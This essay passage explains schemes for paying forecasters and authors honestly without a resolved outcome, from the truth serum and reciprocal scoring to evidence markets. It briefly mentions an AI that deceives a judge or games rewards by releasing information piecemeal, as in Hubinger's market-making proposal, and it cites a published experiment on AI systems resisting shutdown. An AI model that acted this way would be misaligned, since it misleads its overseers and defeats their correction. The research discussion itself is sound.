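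Even with enough questions, experts can coordinate on a feature that is easy to see. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade essays by length or number of grammatical mistakes. Suppose our two experts say "likely" whenever a question mentions a date after 2060, which half of the questions do. They always agree, and they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so they earn 0.5 per question instead of the 0.28 they earned honestly. Gao and colleagues proved that when such features exist, no rule that relies only on people's reports can guarantee that honesty pays best without advance knowledge of how their evidence is related.

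They recommend having a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, check a random sample of the work. The teacher rewards students for matching the evaluator on that sample and gives them a fixed reward for everything else. This gives a stronger guarantee than many peer-prediction rules combined with checks, and needs fewer checks. However, a funder asking whether AI will cause extinction has no comparable evaluator whose answer it could treat as close to the truth.

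### Experiments on honesty and effort

In the least encouraging experiment, people learned to game the system. Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited 1,988 people online in 2014 for 861 short games, reported in *Trick or Treat*. Each player saw a sweet from one of two kinds of house and then claimed to have received either M&M's or gummy bears. They could see what others had claimed in earlier rounds but could not talk to one another.

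In one version, three players could expect $0.91 per round if all were honest, but $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. By the end of 20 rounds, players had settled on M&M's in about 46% of the games and on honesty in only about 5%. When claiming either sweet paid equally, players in 36% of the games still settled on gummy bears, the more common sweet. In another version, honesty paid $0.50 and everyone making the same claim paid only $0.15. Hardly any games ended with everyone making the same claim, but none ended with everyone being honest.

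When Gao and colleagues paid people $0.90 per round regardless of what they claimed, two thirds told the truth throughout. But telling the truth in this game took no effort, and playing 20 rounds with the same partners gave people plenty of time to coordinate. Experts answering a one-off survey would have less opportunity to do so.

Tests of the Bayesian truth serum have gone better, though they may not show that the formula works. Researchers usually tell participants that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining the scoring. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and points out that it would work equally well without a truth serum, as long as people believed the claim. The claim may also be false, because honest answers earn the most only if everyone else is honest and the formula's assumptions hold.

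In one experiment, Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would give to charity. Those who had to give the money gave 44%. Those asked hypothetically said 77%, but the figure fell to 47% among those who were told that the truth serum rewarded honesty. Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee found a weaker effect when students voted on donating to a public good. Support was 40% when the vote counted, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical but used the truth serum. The truth serum had an effect only among women and inexperienced participants.

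Other studies found smaller effects or none. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues saw no difference between the truth serum and a flat fee when they asked people about health and well-being. Philipp Schoenegger found that the serum changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments did isolate the effect of the scoring formula by showing people their scores without promising that honest answers would earn more. As the survey went on, participants claimed to recognise fewer made-up names.

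Researchers used the truth serum to score experts' long-range forecasts of energy prices, which the experts made by choosing among seven ranges. For oil prices in Australia, forecasts of an 11% to 25% rise and of a rise above 50% both earned high scores, but forecasts in between earned a negative score. Lehmann considers this pattern senseless and takes it as a sign that the experts did not meet the truth serum's assumptions.

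The best evidence that comparing answers can make people work harder comes from peer betting, a simpler rule in which people bet on how many others will give a particular answer. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked participants which of two boxes of coloured marbles a computer had selected. Participants could do an extra, unpaid task to see a marble from the selected box. Those who bet on their peers did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer than people who bet on the box itself. Participants who did more tasks made more accurate choices. The researchers explained the payments in full and never suggested that honesty was best. In a separate study, a closely related rule had no effect on honesty. Lehmann does not yet recommend using such rules in science, business or policy.

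### Sincere answers can be wrong

These rules cannot distinguish a true belief from a false one that experts sincerely hold. In the truth-serum example, experts who answer "5% or more" earn 0.29 whether the risk is 50% or one in a million. If the whole profession misreads the same evidence in the same way, the funder still pays the experts in full.

An expert who discovers the mistake may even lose money by reporting it. Suppose everyone predicts that 3% of experts will answer "5% or more", but only 1% do so, because hardly anyone else has noticed the mistake. Each expert in that 1% earns ln(0.01/0.03), or about −1.10, while each expert in the mistaken majority earns about 0.02. An expert could still hope to gain by reporting the mistake if they expect others to find it too, but not if they know that the discovery is new.

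Paying experts to be sincere is still worthwhile if they would otherwise hide what they think. An AI company's employee might publicly call the risk small while privately believing it to be 20%. A funder would want to know the private estimate, but would have to judge separately whether it was sound.

Honest answers can also help to identify accurate forecasters when the group as a whole knows something. Juntao Wang and colleagues ranked people in past forecasting tournaments by five kinds of peer-prediction score, without using the outcomes. Combining the forecasts of the top 10% slightly improved accuracy on many sets of questions. Because those questions had resolved, the researchers could check that agreement with the group was correlated with accuracy. Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets rely on a similar correlation when they reward people for matching forecasters who are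 likely to be better informed.

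## Paying forecasters to predict other skilled forecasters

A funder that cannot wait until 2100 for a question to resolve can still find out what proven forecasters conclude after studying it carefully. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed using that conclusion in place of the unknown outcome. Reciprocal scoring compares forecasters only with people who have already forecast well on resolved questions, whereas most peer-prediction rules compare an expert with whoever else answered.

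In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes imagined a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick, so they have no reason to consider which face is prettiest. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem only if forecasters believe that the others are trying to find the truth.

### How reciprocal scoring works

The organiser splits skilled forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate. Each forecaster's payment falls with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as both teams have answered.

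Paying experts quickly solves much of the problem with forecasts of extinction. When the Brier payment was due in 2100, an expert who reported 0.38% instead of an honest 3% lost only 1.5 cents. If the funder instead applies the same formula to the gap between the expert's forecast and the other team's median, and the expert expects that median to be 3%, the same false report costs 69 cents straight away.

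Because the funder now compares the forecast with a number such as 3% instead of a 0 or a 1, it can improve the incentive further by deducting $100 for every factor of ten between the forecast and the median. If the median is 3%, reporting 0.38% costs an expert $90. The funder also pays everyone before any catastrophe, so experts no longer gain by reporting zero when they believe the risk is higher.

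The method also works for questions that no outcome could settle. A conditional market might make AI licensing look harmful because governments adopt it only after an accident. Karger and colleagues instead ask for two forecasts, one that assumes no sudden change of policy and one that assumes the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else the same. The difference between the two is the forecasters' estimate of the policy's effect.

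### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 with no effort, find a figure of 100 million in a quick search, or do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. They answer separately, and each wins a large prize if all three answers match.

This contest has three equilibria, one for each number. If Bob and Charlie both say 0, Anna loses her prize by saying 500 million, even if her modelling is excellent. The organiser cannot tell whether forecasters who agree did careful or lazy work without already knowing the answer.

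Suppose that Anna always does the modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the contest does. Everyone also expects serious modelling to lead to the same figure, and the prize is worth the work. Nobody can now win by answering 0 or 100 million, because Anna will not give the same answer. Karger and colleagues conclude that the only equilibrium is for all three to work hard, and that the same would be true with a million forecasters.

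This conclusion is too strong. If Bob expects Charlie to say 0, Bob cannot win whatever he does, so he might as well not do the work. Charlie can reason the same way about Bob. Anna makes hard work the only way for anyone to win, but Bob and Charlie still have to trust each other to do it. Trust matters even more in the two-team version. One Anna in a team of fifty can barely move its median, so forecasters have to believe that most of the other team is working hard.

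Even hard-working forecasters may have a reason to give answers that differ from what they believe. Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which honesty pays best, but it assumes that forecasters have no shared starting estimate. In practice, forecasters have often read the same reports, so they may share one.

Suppose everyone starts from a published estimate of 100 million deaths, and Anna's own research points to 500 million. If she trusts the two equally, her honest estimate is 300 million. She expects the other team's research to point to 300 million on average, but its members will also give half the weight to the published figure, so she expects their honest answers to average 200 million. To match them, she should say 200 million. If they have made the same calculation, she should say 150 million, then 125 million, and so on until everyone repeats the published figure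 and nobody's research affects the answers. Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen reached a similar result for simpler payments that reward agreement. Lehmann explains that such payments can at best reveal what everyone already knows.

Forecasters who also care about being right will stop partway. If they all care equally about accuracy and the prize, Anna says 233 million, but if they all care ten times as much about the prize as about accuracy, she says 133 million. In this example, raising the prize makes the forecasts less informative.

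### Four temptations

Karger and colleagues concede that their method is not "knave-proof", and discuss four ways in which forecasters might depart from their honest best estimates.

Forecasters may expect the other team to be biased. Someone who thinks the other team underestimates the risk of pandemics earns more by reporting a lower estimate too. The proposed remedy is to recruit only people with strong records on many subjects, so that nobody has much reason to expect a bias. The 2022 report on existential risk by Karger and colleagues adds that forecasters must not be able to guess the other team's leanings. That would be hard to arrange for AI risk, since many forecasters have published their estimates.

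Forecasters may also ignore evidence that they think the other team lacks. Suppose Anna finds an important article in a language few people read, and thinks each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding it. If the other team has fifty members, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

so Anna should take the article into account. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the fifty people search independently. If they follow the same few newsletters and between them cover only as much ground as five independent searchers, the chance that they all miss the article is 59%. With a team of twelve independent searchers, it is 28%. One person finding the article isn't enough either, because that person must then persuade enough teammates to move the median. Karger and colleagues therefore want information to flow freely within each team.

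To discourage laziness, they suggest choosing people who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and holding a side contest for the best explanations. They also suggest keeping membership anonymous, monitoring discussions, and adding more teams to prevent collusion between friends on different teams. In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the blogger Scott Alexander was unsure whether these precautions would stop a determined cheat, but pointed out that people can in theory cheat in any tournament.

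### A randomised test

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, to make ten forecasts for the end of the month. The questions covered Covid-19, oil and share prices, the weather and earthquakes. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, five people chosen at random won $100 each.

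The table gives each group's median error, scaled so that the control group's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Lower scores are better.

| Group | People | Error in best estimates | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy incentive | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
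| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best estimates, rewarding people for matching the superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) worked about as well as ordinary scoring, and both beat the control group. The last column also counts the high and low values people gave to show their uncertainty. By that measure, reciprocal scoring was significantly worse than ordinary scoring (p = 0.03) and improved on the control group by about two thirds as much.

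The experiment tested ordinary participants predicting a separate panel of experts, rather than two teams predicting each other. Lehmann points out that these participants may have assumed that the panel's view was close to the truth. They had read in the instructions that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, which encouraged that assumption.

Participants had to match the forecasts of superforecasters, who were themselves competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. Every question resolved within four weeks. A funder asking about 2100 has no way to reward its panel based on real outcomes like this.

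Related experiments give mixed support. Lehmann reports that in the experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events, scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts worked as well as Brier scoring. In another study, people who earned more for being close to the median forecast of Australian box-office takings did better than random guessing. They were much more accurate on other questions where the real outcome determined their pay, but those questions may have been easier.

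### Two teams forecast the pandemic

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues tried the two-team version on a question they could not resolve. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of Covid-19 with no sudden policy change and under each of 13 policies, two of which were bundles of measures.

The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for a smaller set of policies in 2021. They thought the most effective option was a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent no deaths that year.

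However, their forecasts of total deaths were far too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and forecasters put the chance of more than 300,000 deaths at only 5%. The count had reached almost 317,000 by late September. The forecasters might still have been right about which policies worked best, but they made a large shared error despite agreeing with each other.

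Later research allows a partial check of the ranking. A study of 114 European regions also found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. Closer agreement would not have impressed Alexander much, because forecasters could look up the best published paper and repeat its results.

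In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their true belief by about 15% on average. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. The website displayed that median, so it was easy to copy. Four people also said the other team might be biased, and three said they had information it lacked.

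### Markets that settle themselves

The two teams produce two separate medians, and neither team can learn from the other. Srinivasan and colleagues, who include Karger, designed a market in which each forecaster builds on everyone who came before. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome, and an earlier forecaster who changed the market's forecast from p to q receives

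r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose the funder pays $1,000 per point and a forecaster raises the forecast chance of catastrophe from 5% to 8%. The forecaster earns $18 if the last forecast is 10% and loses $7 if it is 5%.

The last forecaster's prediction is a good stand-in for the truth because that forecaster has seen the most evidence. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls this forecaster "extremely powerful", but explains that the random ending prevents abuse because nobody knows they are last until it is too late to use that power.

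Earlier forecasters can also cheat by exaggerating. They gain if this makes the last forecaster more certain, because two people who agree on 90% score better than two who agree on 50%. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last few forecasters a flat fee, and score each of the others only against someone who comes well after them. The evidence that arrives in between leaves the exaggeration with little influence on the later forecast.

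The number of people needed depends on how good their evidence is. Suppose each forecaster has one independent clue that points the right way 70% of the time. By the paper's formula, 45 people must come between a forecaster and the end of the market to guarantee that the belief the forecaster expects the last person to hold is within one percentage point of the forecaster's own. If the clues are right 90% of the time, 11 people are enough. One point is a wide margin when the dispute is between 3% and 0.38%. Narrowing it to a tenth of a point takes 71 people when the clues are right 70% of the time.

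Under these conditions, honest reporting is an equilibrium. The proof also requires forecasters to start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and care only about their average payment. The assumption of independent evidence is the hardest to meet for AI risk, though Srinivasan and colleagues also need it for ordinary prediction markets.

The market discourages laziness better than reciprocal scoring does. If everyone in the market repeats the same number, nobody improves the forecast, so nobody earns anything, whereas under reciprocal scoring two lazy teams that agree collect the full prize. A funder could also reserve the last places in the market for people it trusts. Srinivasan and colleagues have not tested the design on real forecasters, and call such tests the most important next step.

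Experts who exchange only numbers can also miss the evidence behind them. *Collective intelligence in science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely possibilities, one of which is the hypothesis that interests the funder. One expert has ruled out the second possibility and another has ruled out the third, so each gives the hypothesis a probability of 50%. Their combined evidence shows that the hypothesis is true. But if each sees only the other's "50%" and assumes that the other has the same evidence, both will stay at 50%.

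Osipov and Osipov propose adding a chat to a play-money market. When trading ends, a random draw decides which side wins. If the final price is 70%, "yes" has a 70% chance of winning. Someone with evidence for "yes" can buy at a low price, post the evidence and profit when others raise the price. The funder gets reasons as well as a probability, but a trader who posted a convincing mistake would profit in the same way.

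### Predicting one trusted researcher

A funder that trusts one person's judgment more than a panel's could pay forecasters to predict that person's conclusions. In a small experiment, forecasters predicted what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking claims in popular books, would conclude about ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One claim was that Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She then spent six hours investigating eight of the claims, chosen at random.

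Forecasters did not know which claims the researcher would check, so they had a reason to work on all of them. A funder could use the same method to get forecasts on a hundred claims while the researcher checked only ten, if it raised the rewards to offset the chance that a claim goes unchecked.

Nineteen forecasters recruited through effective altruism and forecasting circles predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions well. Their combined score was roughly what someone would get for giving a 70% chance to an event that happened. Van Nostrand's own initial guesses scored far worse, like giving a 5% chance to an event that happened, and a group of online workers also scored far worse than the forecasters. However, the forecasters cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, and each dollar spent on them bought about 73% as much information as a dollar spent on her.

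The organisers called the project an exploration, not a rigorous experiment. Before reaching her conclusions, Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and models, with their opinions and probabilities removed. This may have brought her conclusions closer to their forecasts. The online workers did not know whose conclusions they were predicting. The project used her conclusions as the standard, so it could not show whether either she or the forecasters were right about the Industrial Revolution.

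### When the panel is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that they pay everyone to repeat a respected group's mistakes. Suppose a forecaster finds good evidence that the risk from AI is 20%, but expects the other team's median to be 1%. If the funder deducts $100 for every factor of ten between the forecast and that median, the forecaster expects to lose about $130 by reporting 20%. The forecaster could avoid the loss by convincing the other team, but the rules against collusion forbid any contact.

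Choosing better forecasters helps only if their skill extends to the question being asked. The Forecasting Research Institute has since used reciprocal scoring on AI risk, where nobody has a track record of long-range forecasts. Alexander was excited by the method, but thought that people who distrusted ordinary experts on Covid-19 restrictions would have distrusted this panel for the same reasons.

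In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues accept that two teams may agree because of "shared misconceptions". They recommend treating scores based on such agreement "warily" and trusting them only when they prove useful, for example by reducing random noise in forecasts or by predicting outcomes that people can check. To test whether they do, the report would pair every slow question with a reciprocal one. For instance, forecasters would give their own probability for an event in 2030 and also predict the other team's median. The organiser could score the second answer at once and check both against the outcome in 2030.

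Repeating this over different periods would show how quickly reciprocal forecasts lose their value. Karger and colleagues predicted, but did not show, that they would lose it more slowly than ordinary forecasts do. They reasoned that people take more care when they will get feedback within days.

Asking forecasters for both their own estimate and a prediction of the panel's median also helps to identify informed dissenters. A forecaster who predicts the median accurately but disagrees with it understands the panel's reasoning and may know something the panel has missed. The funder would still have to find out what that was, and paying for personal estimates according to their closeness to the panel's median would discourage dissent.

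In another variation, forecasters predict the views of several groups, so that no single group is the standard. Scoblic and colleagues identified four schools of thought about China and proposed looking for forecasters who could predict what each school's members would say. A funder could pay people to predict the estimates of both worried and sceptical AI researchers. This would reward them for understanding each side, but the funder would still have to decide which side was right.

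## Paying arguments for the accuracy they produce

Paying authors to persuade rewards a misleading essay as readily as a sound one, and a forecasting prize gives forecasters no reason to explain their forecasts. A funder could avoid both problems by paying authors only when their arguments make readers' forecasts more accurate.

### Scoring the reader's forecast

Karger and colleagues propose a formula for this. Each reader forecasts an event before reading an explanation (p) and again afterwards (q), and the author receives the average across readers of

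(p − x)² − (q − x)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This is the average fall in the readers' Brier scores.

Suppose an essay moves a reader from 20% to 40%. If the event happens, the reader's Brier score falls from 0.64 to 0.36 and the author earns 0.28. If it does not, the score rises from 0.04 to 0.16 and the author loses 0.12. An author whose own credence is c expects

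0.28c − 0.12(1 − c) = 0.4c − 0.12

This is positive only if c is above 30%, halfway between the reader's two forecasts. An author who privately believes 25% loses money on average by persuading the reader to raise their forecast to 40%.

If an argument moves a reader from p to q, its author can expect to be paid (p − c)² − (q − c)², where c is the author's own credence. The author cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals c, so the expected payment is highest when the reader ends at c. The table shows the expected payments for an author whose credence is 50% and a reader who starts at 20%.

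| Reader's forecast after reading | Author's expected payment |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0 |
| 40% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 95% | −0.11 |

A skilled writer therefore has a reason to hold back, because frightening this reader into a forecast of 95% leaves the writer worse off than writing nothing.

The formula is Hanson's market scoring rule applied to someone else's belief. A trader in Hanson's market changes the forecast directly, while an author has to persuade the reader to change it. In both cases, the payments for successive changes to a forecast add up to the payment for moving straight from the first value to the last. An author who moves a reader from 40% to 60% and back earns nothing overall, but would earn two fees under Katja Grace's scheme.

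The rule also pays for rebuttals. If a bad essay has raised a reader's probability from 20% to 70%, a critic who believes the probability is 20% expects to earn 0.25 by moving the reader back to it. Neither philanthropic contest offered critics a comparable reward.

With several readers, the author may need to raise some forecasts and lower others. Suppose the author believes the probability is 40% and has two readers, whose forecasts are 20% and 60%. In expectation, an alarming essay that raises both forecasts by 20 points earns 0.04 from the first reader and loses 0.12 on the second, an average loss of 0.04. An essay that brings both readers to 40% earns an average of 0.04.

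This depends on authors being able to lose money. If the funder pays for improvements but cannot collect for damage, an essay that moves a reader from 20% to 40% earns 0.28 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The author then gains by pushing the reader's probability as high as possible, whatever the author believes. The funder could require a deposit or add a fixed fee that covers the largest possible loss, but the fee would also go to essays that move nobody.

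Readers need incentives too, since they could ignore good arguments or falsely report changing their minds. Karger and colleagues propose a tournament in which two teams exchange explanations, and each tries to move the other's forecasts in the right direction. Each team's own accuracy also counts, so a team does worse if it rejects a good explanation or accepts a bad one. If Team A moves Team B's forecasts a long way but makes them worse, Team A's victory is "hollow". Karger and colleagues would repeat the exercise after the events resolve, with each team explaining why its own forecasts and its rival's succeeded or failed.

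If teams also compete on accuracy, a team's good explanation helps its rivals, so the prize for explanations would have to outweigh the damage to the team's own ranking.

Even a well-balanced tournament pays authors for leading readers to accurate forecasts, whether or not their arguments are sound. An author who believes the probability is 50% could use an invented statistic to move a reader there from 20%, and would earn as much as someone who did so with sound evidence.

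### Getting experts to show their reasons

The funder also needs to know the experts' reasons to combine their forecasts correctly, because the forecasts alone don't show whether the experts relied on the same evidence. Suppose two experts each report evidence that doubles the odds. A funder that starts at 15% should go to 41% if their evidence is separate, but only to 26% if both are relying on the same experiment.

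Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, calculate how much explanations help when experts share evidence. If any two experts have half their evidence in common, the numbers alone from ten experts are worth about as much as those from 1.8 independent experts. With explanations, the same ten are worth 5.5 independent experts if each expert after the first adds half an expert's worth of new evidence, but only about 2 if each adds half as much new evidence as the one before.

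In their design, experts report one at a time to a supervisor, who records a new forecast after each report. Each expert is paid according to how much the supervisor's forecast improved, as in the formula above but with the logarithmic score. This payment alone would not lead experts to explain their numbers, because writing an explanation takes effort and a supervisor who trusts the expert would change the forecast just as much without one. The supervisor therefore has to commit in advance to ignoring any number that arrives without an explanation.

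If the payments cover the experts' effort, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. But honesty is strictly best only for the forecasts. Experts earn the same from any explanation that fits their true number, so the invented statistic earns as much as a true explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest adding a reward based on the supervisor's later scores, because later experts can make full use only of a true explanation. They have not yet tested the design on real experts.

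### Waiting for the rebuttal

These payments all need an outcome. For a question about 2070, the funder has to put some other number, r, in place of x, so that the author receives

(p − r)² − (q − r)²

An author's expected payment now depends only on the average value they expect r to take, and it is highest when they bring the reader to that value. They still have a reason to be honest if they expect r to match their own credence, but if they expect r to reflect a popular mistake, they earn more by spreading the mistake.

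The simplest substitute is the judge's own belief after hearing the replies. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that if the funder pays before the replies, a seller can earn more by withholding context. In the paper's example, a buyer of information starts at 10%. One fact raises this to 40%, but with some further context the right answer is 20%. If the buyer pays immediately by the square of the change, the seller earns 0.09 for the fact alone and only 0.01 for the fact with its context. A buyer who knew that the seller had the context could treat silence as bad news, as Milgrom's buyer does, but the buyer may not know that the context exists.

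Suppose the buyer instead waits until someone else has supplied the context, and uses the resulting 20% as r. The seller now loses 0.03 by giving the fact alone, and still earns 0.01 by giving the full account.

A funder could similarly publish each essay, invite rebuttals for six months and then record the judge's belief. If an essay raises the judge's belief from 20% to 60% and the rebuttals lower it to 25%, the author loses 0.12. Under the Future Fund's rules, an essay that raised the Fund's credence from 15% to 60% could have won $500,000 before anyone replied.

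If nobody writes a good rebuttal, or the judge fails to recognise one, r stays at 60% and the author of the misleading essay earns 0.16. Authors would therefore have an incentive to make errors that few people have the knowledge or patience to find.

The judge also needs to decide which replies are worth reading. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose giving this job to an AI assistant, which can inspect information for sale but passes it to the buyer only if the buyer pays. Other sellers can offer the assistant comments on that information, then comments on those comments, up to a fixed depth. The assistant has to consider what it bought at every level when it makes the final decision. In their example, one note warns that raw legumes are toxic, and a comment on it adds that boiling removes the toxins. If the assistant used the comment only to evaluate the warning and then discarded it, the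 buyer would choose rice even though boiled legumes would be healthier.

### Predicting the judge's final belief

The funder may not have to wait for the rebuttals if someone can predict their effect. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) proposes training two AI models to do this. The predictor estimates what a human judge will believe at the end of the process, and the trader looks for an argument that will shift this estimate as far as possible. The judge sees the argument, the predictor updates its estimate, and the process repeats until the estimate stops changing. After training, the developers keep only the predictor.

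Hubinger compares the predictor to a market price. Someone who can influence an event can profit if the price doesn't yet reflect that influence, so a stable price already reflects everything such people could do. Similarly, a stable prediction reflects every argument the trader could use on the judge.

Suppose the predictor predicts that the judge will finish at 20%. The trader finds an argument that would immediately move the judge to 60%, but it has a flaw that a later argument would expose. A well-trained predictor accounts for that exposure and stays at 20%, so the flawed argument earns no reward. An argument with no good rebuttal moves the prediction to 60% and earns the full reward. To make exposure more likely, Hubinger would let the trader question a saved copy of itself from the earlier round, or inspect that copy's internal workings for signs of deliberate lying.

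The trader must care only about the reward for its current argument. A trader that planned ahead could release information in small pieces to collect more rewards, which is why the alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejected Grace's scheme. Hubinger thinks developers could train an AI system not to plan ahead for later rewards. Human experts do plan ahead, so a funder that paid them for shifting a prediction would face the problem Christiano identified.

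This method still rewards persuasion if the judge's final belief is wrong. Hubinger acknowledges that the process could settle on a falsehood if the judge finds false arguments more convincing than true ones. The judge can also end up wrong when every statement is true. Suppose a judge wants to know how many of 100 coins show heads, can look at only 20, and assumes that half of the rest are heads. If 50 coins show heads and the trader reveals 20 of those, the judge will conclude that there are 60. A perfect predictor would also say 60, because it predicts the judge's final belief rather than the actual number of heads.

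*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version on 16 language models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, all now well behind the best systems. One copy of a model answered a question with a probability, and another copy argued for the largest possible change to it. This continued for up to ten answers. The final answers were more accurate than the first ones in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and test. The changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of about 20% to a loss of about 3.5%, and gpt-oss-120b, one of the larger models, ended up less accurate on four of its five tests.

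The copy that judged the arguments also made the predictions, so the experiment tested whether being challenged improves a model's answers and did not test Hubinger's payment rule. Gho and colleagues assumed that both copies argued in good faith, and did not test deceptive traders.

### Later panels and random investigations

If the funder doubts that its judge will ever admit a mistake, it can let other people supply r. It might promise in 2026 to appoint a new panel in 2031 and score each essay against the panel's conclusion. The panel would have five more years of evidence, and at 5% interest a dollar paid in 2031 would still be worth 78 cents in 2026.

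An author would then have to predict the panel's opinions in 2031. Suppose the judge is at 10% and the author believes 20%, but expects the panel to say 5%. The author would lose 0.02 on average by convincing the judge of 20%, but would earn 0.0025 by bringing the judge down to 5%. Authors could also spend the five years lobbying likely panelists. Keeping the essays from the panel would prevent some of this, but the panel would also miss any good arguments in them.

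*Tell Me Why* includes a version that needs no outcome and is meant to limit this kind of influence. It ends at random, like a self-resolving market, and the funder's last recorded belief serves as r. Later experts can correct a misleading explanation before it ends, but if they share the mistake, the explanation will still be rewarded.

The funder could choose its panel by past accuracy. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to measure this in forecasting contests. Ordinary contests compare each forecast with what happened, which involves a lot of luck. If an event really had a 5% chance and happened anyway, a forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88. WOMAC instead compares that forecast with the average forecast of the contestants who were most accurate on the other questions. If that average is 4%, the forecaster's error is only 0.0004.

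Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two past contests, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. In both, WOMAC scores predicted forecasters' accuracy on held-out questions better than ordinary scores did. They also prove that, under certain conditions, honest forecasting is an equilibrium in a contest that scores people against the true probabilities. They have no such proof for WOMAC, which only estimates those probabilities. Data from past contests also can't show how forecasters would behave if they knew they were being scored this way.

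WOMAC needs some resolved questions to identify which forecasters are accurate. A funder could use questions about AI in 2027 to choose a panel for questions about 2070, but an author who could fool that panel would still profit.

A funder could also investigate a few randomly chosen claims very thoroughly, as in the experiment with Elizabeth Van Nostrand's research. Suppose the funder collects essays on 100 claims, can afford to investigate five, and multiplies the payments by 20 to compensate. At a basic rate of $10,000 per point, an author who moves the judge from 20% to 40% has a 95% chance of receiving nothing. If the funder investigates the claim, the author receives $48,000 if the investigator concludes that the claim is 90% likely, and owes $20,000 if the investigator concludes that it is 5% likely. Many authors would be unwilling or unable to take that risk.

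The method works best for claims that an investigator can nearly settle, such as whether a published experiment on AI systems resisting shutdown replicates. An investigator who spent six months on the chance of catastrophe by 2070 would produce only a more careful opinion, and authors would try to persuade the investigator instead of the judge.

### Letting the evidence decide

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the collected evidence to determine who wins. Traders can submit a forecast, a piece of evidence or both. The main example is a market on which of several language models is best at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer, and each model gets the question right or wrong.

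The forecasts earn money under Hanson's logarithmic rule, multiplied by an amount β that falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader who changes the forecast of the eventual winner from p to q receives

(β after the trade) × ln q − (β before the trade) × ln p

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so lowering β raises the payment. Suppose the forecast is 50% and a trader submits evidence that lowers β from $1,000 to $900 without changing the forecast. The trader earns $100 × ln 2, or $69, whichever side wins, so even someone who refuses to gamble can earn money by contributing. If the forecast were already 95%, the same evidence would earn only about $20 on average, by the market's odds. The market therefore pays most for evidence when the forecast is most uncertain.

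Without an outside outcome, the market closes after collecting a set number of items and picks the winner by a weighted lottery. Suppose 70% of 200 items support answer A and 30% support answer B. A wins 88% of the time if the lottery's "temperature" is 0.2, but only 60% of the time if it is 1.

The higher temperature reduces the gain from withholding evidence. By the paper's formula, a trader who holds 10 of the 200 items could shift the lottery's odds by up to 12.5 percentage points by withholding some of them at the lower temperature, but by at most 2.5 points at the higher one. Hossain and colleagues prove that a high enough temperature makes the gain from withholding evidence as small as the organiser likes, which makes the mechanism approximately truthful. The lottery then often picks the answer with less support, but they point out that the organiser can ignore its result and study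 the evidence directly.

The proof assumes that traders already have their evidence and can withhold but not forge it. It also assumes that each item either supports or refutes each answer, and that all items count equally. These assumptions suit test questions much better than AI risk. Suppose one finding is 20 times as likely if catastrophe is coming, and five others are each 1.1 times as likely if it is not. Together they favour catastrophe by about 12 to 1, but a count of the items favours safety by 5 to 1. A trader who has bet on safety also has a reason to look for more weak findings of that kind, which the model does not cover because it assumes that gathering evidence takes no effort.

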